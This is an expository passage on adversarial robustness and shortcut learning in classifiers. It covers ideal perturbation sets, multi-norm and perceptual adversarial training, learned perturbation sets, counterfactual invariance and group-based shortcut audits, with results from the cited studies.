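A defender of robustness can blame most of its failures on the perturbation set. Robust networks still use bird feeders because no change in the set is large enough to remove one, and certified digit classifiers label some images differently from people because the set includes changes that turn one digit into another. In the hospital tag example, changing the set was enough to make robust training favour the lungs. On this view, researchers only need to find the right set. A short proof shows what that set would achieve.

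### The ideal set

Let c(x) stand for the endorsed features of a picture x, such as the shape and coat of an animal. The ideal perturbation set for x contains every input with the same endorsed features and nothing else:

S(x) = { x′ : c(x′) = c(x) }

Suppose a classifier f is fully robust, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x and every x′ in S(x). Any two inputs with the same endorsed features then get the same answer. Someone who knew only c(x) could find the answer by running f on any input with those features. If h is the rule that connects features to answers in this way, then

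f(x) = h(c(x)) for every x

and nothing else in the picture can affect the answer. A cow on grass and the same cow on sand must get the same label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove a version of this result in terms of cause and effect.

No ℓp ball comes close to this set. Suppose a 224 by 224 colour photograph shows a distant cow that fills 20 by 20 pixels, with ground covering half of the picture. Painting over the cow by shifting each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 is an ℓ2 change of √(1,200 × 0.5²), or about 17.3. Shifting each of the ground's 75,264 colour values by 0.2 is a change of √(75,264 × 0.2²), or about 54.9. A ball of radius 10 leaves out the new ground colour. A ball of radius 60 includes that colour but also a picture with no cow in it. A ball of radius 30 has both faults, since it leaves out the new ground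 colour and includes the picture with no cow. Tramèr and colleagues expect this conflict in any dataset that contains small objects.

As with the hospital tag, a researcher can build the ideal set only if they already know which features people endorse. Building part of the set is much easier. Pasting the same cow onto grass and then onto sand produces two members of the same set. The researcher can do this without saying what makes it a cow, but it is hard to know when the set is complete.

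Even with the complete perturbation set, the proof only limits what information the model uses, and people could still reject h, the rule for using it. A classifier that looks only at the lungs and reports pneumonia whenever they are clear is fully robust. An accuracy test would catch this, but it could miss subtler misuse. A loan model might use only income and repayment history, both of which people endorse, and still give one missed payment from ten years ago far more weight than anyone would accept.

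### Combining several norms

The simplest way to enlarge a perturbation set is to combine familiar ones. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran several attacks on each training picture and trained the network on the altered version that raised its loss the most. Their CIFAR-10 networks faced ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and either ℓ1 changes, which limit the sum of all the shifts, or small rotations and translations. The table gives the share of 1,000 test pictures that a network classified correctly under both attacks, applied separately.

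| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Both attacks, tested on blends of the two | 58.0% | 56.0% |

Robustness to one kind of change carried over poorly to the other, and training on both fixed much of this problem. However, the jointly trained network did worse than separate networks, which reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. Combining a weaker rotation with a weaker pixel attack also lowered the network's accuracy by almost ten points, even though it had trained on both rotations and pixel attacks. A perturbation set made by listing kinds of change can therefore omit their combinations.

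Tramèr and Boneh also prove a limit in Tsipras and colleagues' model, which the X-ray example borrows. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the hospital tag but can shift the average of the 1,600 faint signs by only 2/1,600, or 0.00125. Adding ℓ1 changes to the original ℓ∞ set therefore exposes the tag classifier. But no classifier can then average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, because the ℓ∞ attacker can erase the signs of disease and the ℓ1 attacker can remove the tag. Merging sets helps when the original set is too small, but not when it is already too large.

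Later work has not removed these problems. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built an ImageNet benchmark from attacks that developers had not trained against, and found that existing defences gave little protection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on other norms and on common distortions such as blur and snow. Its 7,200 measurements show that performance on these tests depends heavily on the network's design and earlier training, so the perturbation set alone doesn't determine how far robustness extends. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes the trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent.

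### Changes that people can't see

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed at the set of all changes too subtle for people to notice. They measured the distance between two pictures inside a neural network instead of between pixels:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's internal values for x, rescaled layer by layer. This distance is called LPIPS. To check it against human perception, the researchers showed online participants a photograph and an altered version for one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. With AlexNet as the network, an attack's average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

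They then trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, using attacks limited by this distance. They tested the networks against five other attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, changes to the JPEG encoding, slight spatial distortion and recolouring. The table's third column counts only pictures that the network classified correctly under all five, and the fourth averages accuracy over the attacks that the network hadn't trained on.

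| Training | Unaltered pictures | All five attacks | Attacks not trained on | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training beat training with either norm on attacks it had never included, so its robustness carries over better. But the proof requires full robustness within the perceptual set, where a strong attack left only 2.4% of the network's answers correct (last column). In this version, the classifier also supplies φ, so training it changes the perturbation set too.

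Full robustness to imperceptible changes wouldn't be enough either, because a network could have it and still identify hummingbirds by their feeders. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual set excludes visible alterations such as patches, even when they don't change what the picture shows. It mainly addresses the complaint that ℓp balls are too large, and does little about visible shortcuts.

The choice of distance also matters. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version designed to withstand attacks on the distance measure. A perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network was fairly robust to attacks limited by LPIPS but highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new version. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a perceptual distance to separate large perturbations that change what people see from those that don't. This is closer to the ideal set, which allows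 large changes as long as the label stays the same.

### Sets learned from examples

People who can't define a perturbation set can still collect members of it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and a changed version, and train a generator g to produce such changes. The set is then

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

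where z is a list of numbers that controls the change. An attacker searches over z instead of over pixels, so one small step in z can add fog to the whole picture.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and pixelation, and kept three others out of training. The last column of the table shows accuracy under the worst change found in the learned set, at a radius that covers half of the real examples.

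| Training | Unaltered pictures | The 12 corruptions | Three others | Worst change in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| Corrupted pictures, no attack | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

The network trained against the learned set did almost as well on the three unfamiliar corruptions as on the 12 familiar ones, and it lost very little accuracy on unaltered pictures. However, the unfamiliar corruptions were similar to the familiar ones, with one each from the weather, blur and digital groups. In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter learned lighting changes from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in each scene. Compared with simply training on the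 differently lit photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered it under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

Wong and Kolter propose two checks on a learned perturbation set. It should contain a close match for every real change in the collected pairs, and it should assign those changes high probability. A set containing every possible picture would pass the first check. The second discourages such a broad set, but neither tests whether the most extreme members still show the same object.

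People supply their judgement by choosing the pairs. Pairing a clear photograph with a foggy one marks fog as irrelevant, and pairing X-rays with and without the hospital tag would do the same for the tag. Learned sets are the most practical route towards the ideal set because people only have to recognise that two pictures are equivalent, although someone must still think of varying the tag. Certificates for meaningful changes also depend on someone thinking of the relevant change.

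### Invariance to a named factor

Veitch and colleagues begin with the factor that shouldn't matter, which they call Z. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from film reviews, and Z is the genre. Replacing the comedian Adam Sandler with the romantic lead Hugh Grant should not change the predicted rating.

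Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues identify conditions that an invariant model must meet on ordinary data. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes signs in an X-ray, the model's scores must have the same distribution for every value of Z among examples with the same label. In some cases where the input causes the label, as when readers vote a review helpful because of its text, the scores must have the same distribution for every value of Z across all examples, whatever their labels. Training then penalizes violations of the relevant condition and needs no edited examples.

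In one experiment, researchers planted a shortcut in Amazon clothing reviews by replacing words such as "the" with "thexxxxx" so that the replacements correlated with the review's score. After training with the right penalty, switching the planted words changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. With the wrong penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and accuracy also fell. On unmodified reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the factor it was meant to ignore. Too strong a penalty can also make a model ignore its input. When tested on whether one sentence contradicts another, an over-penalised model gave the same answer every time, like the classifier that always says "panda".

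Passing the statistical condition doesn't prove invariance, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a classifier might answer "pneumonia" for bright X-rays from one hospital and dark X-rays from the other. If brightness is unrelated to disease and half of the X-rays at each hospital are bright, the classifier gives each answer equally often at both. It passes the condition, yet switching the hospital tag would reverse every answer. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of such conditions limits how often a yes-or-no model would change its answer.

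They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z doesn't influence. If Z influences every variable, only constant functions are invariant. For example, if a scanner affects every pixel value of an X-ray, requiring complete invariance to the scanner might leave a model nothing to diagnose the patient from, even though a doctor can still read the X-ray.

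### Testing for shortcuts directly

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut doesn't need a complete perturbation set. They can sort test pictures by whether the shortcut agrees with the label and report the lowest accuracy of any group. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) applied this test to a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured on land or water backgrounds, with a semi-transparent watermark added as a second shortcut. In training, the watermark matched the type of bird 90% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.9% on test pictures like those in training, but 66.5% on its worst group.

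A norm-bounded robustness test can miss this gap, but the group test covers only shortcuts that someone has labelled. It can also mislead if it breaks only one shortcut at a time. Suppose the bird adds 1 point to the score for the correct class, the background adds or subtracts 3, and the watermark adds or subtracts 2. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so the answer is right. If retraining stops the network from using the background, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the watermark.

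Alavi proves that, in a linear model, removing a shortcut can hurt some groups in this way but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The pattern was the same in the photographs. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. But training that removed one of the two shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8% or 93.4%, depending on the shortcut, and removing both raised it to 98.2%.

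Auditors can also insert or remove a suspected feature and compare the network's output on the two versions of the picture. This isolates the feature's effect more cleanly than comparing groups of different pictures. Repairs such as SpuFix use the same kind of evidence. But checking only whether the answer changes can miss shortcuts when several of them support the same answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. In three of five training runs, no single edit changed enough answers to reveal a shortcut, because the other seven usually kept the answer the same. Measuring changes in the score instead revealed all eight.

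Both tests depend on someone suspecting the shortcut, and automated discovery tries to remove that requirement. In Alavi's method, an AI model captions pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and pictures that it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences between the two groups into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The method then edits pictures to test each hypothesis, automatically rejects edits that damage the object, and retrains the classifier on the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds (without the watermark), UrbanCars and CelebA. UrbanCars has misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, and CelebA tests whether a classifier of blond hair relies on gender.

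| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Last layer retrained with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Automated discovery, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | – |
| Automated discovery, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

With exact edits, the method beat one that was given each picture's group. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the language model only had to choose from a short list of edits that already included the right ones. Coverage was poor when an image generator made the edits. On the benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of accepted background edits changed the type of background.

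Validators also let through edits that change the object itself. When training removed only the background shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% if 5% of the edited pictures had the bird replaced with one of the other class but kept the old label. Such edits train the network to ignore the bird, so it relies on the watermark instead.

Alavi also tried something close to adversarial training, in which one network searched for damaging edits and a second model accepted those that seemed to preserve the label. The search painted over the objects, but the second model accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. Training on them never improved worst-group accuracy by more than chance variation between runs. With a perfect validator in place of the second model, the search found almost no usable edits.

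Discovery from captions misses pixel patterns that nobody can see, because captions describe only visible things, such as a beach or a watermark. Robustness tests are strongest on these invisible patterns.
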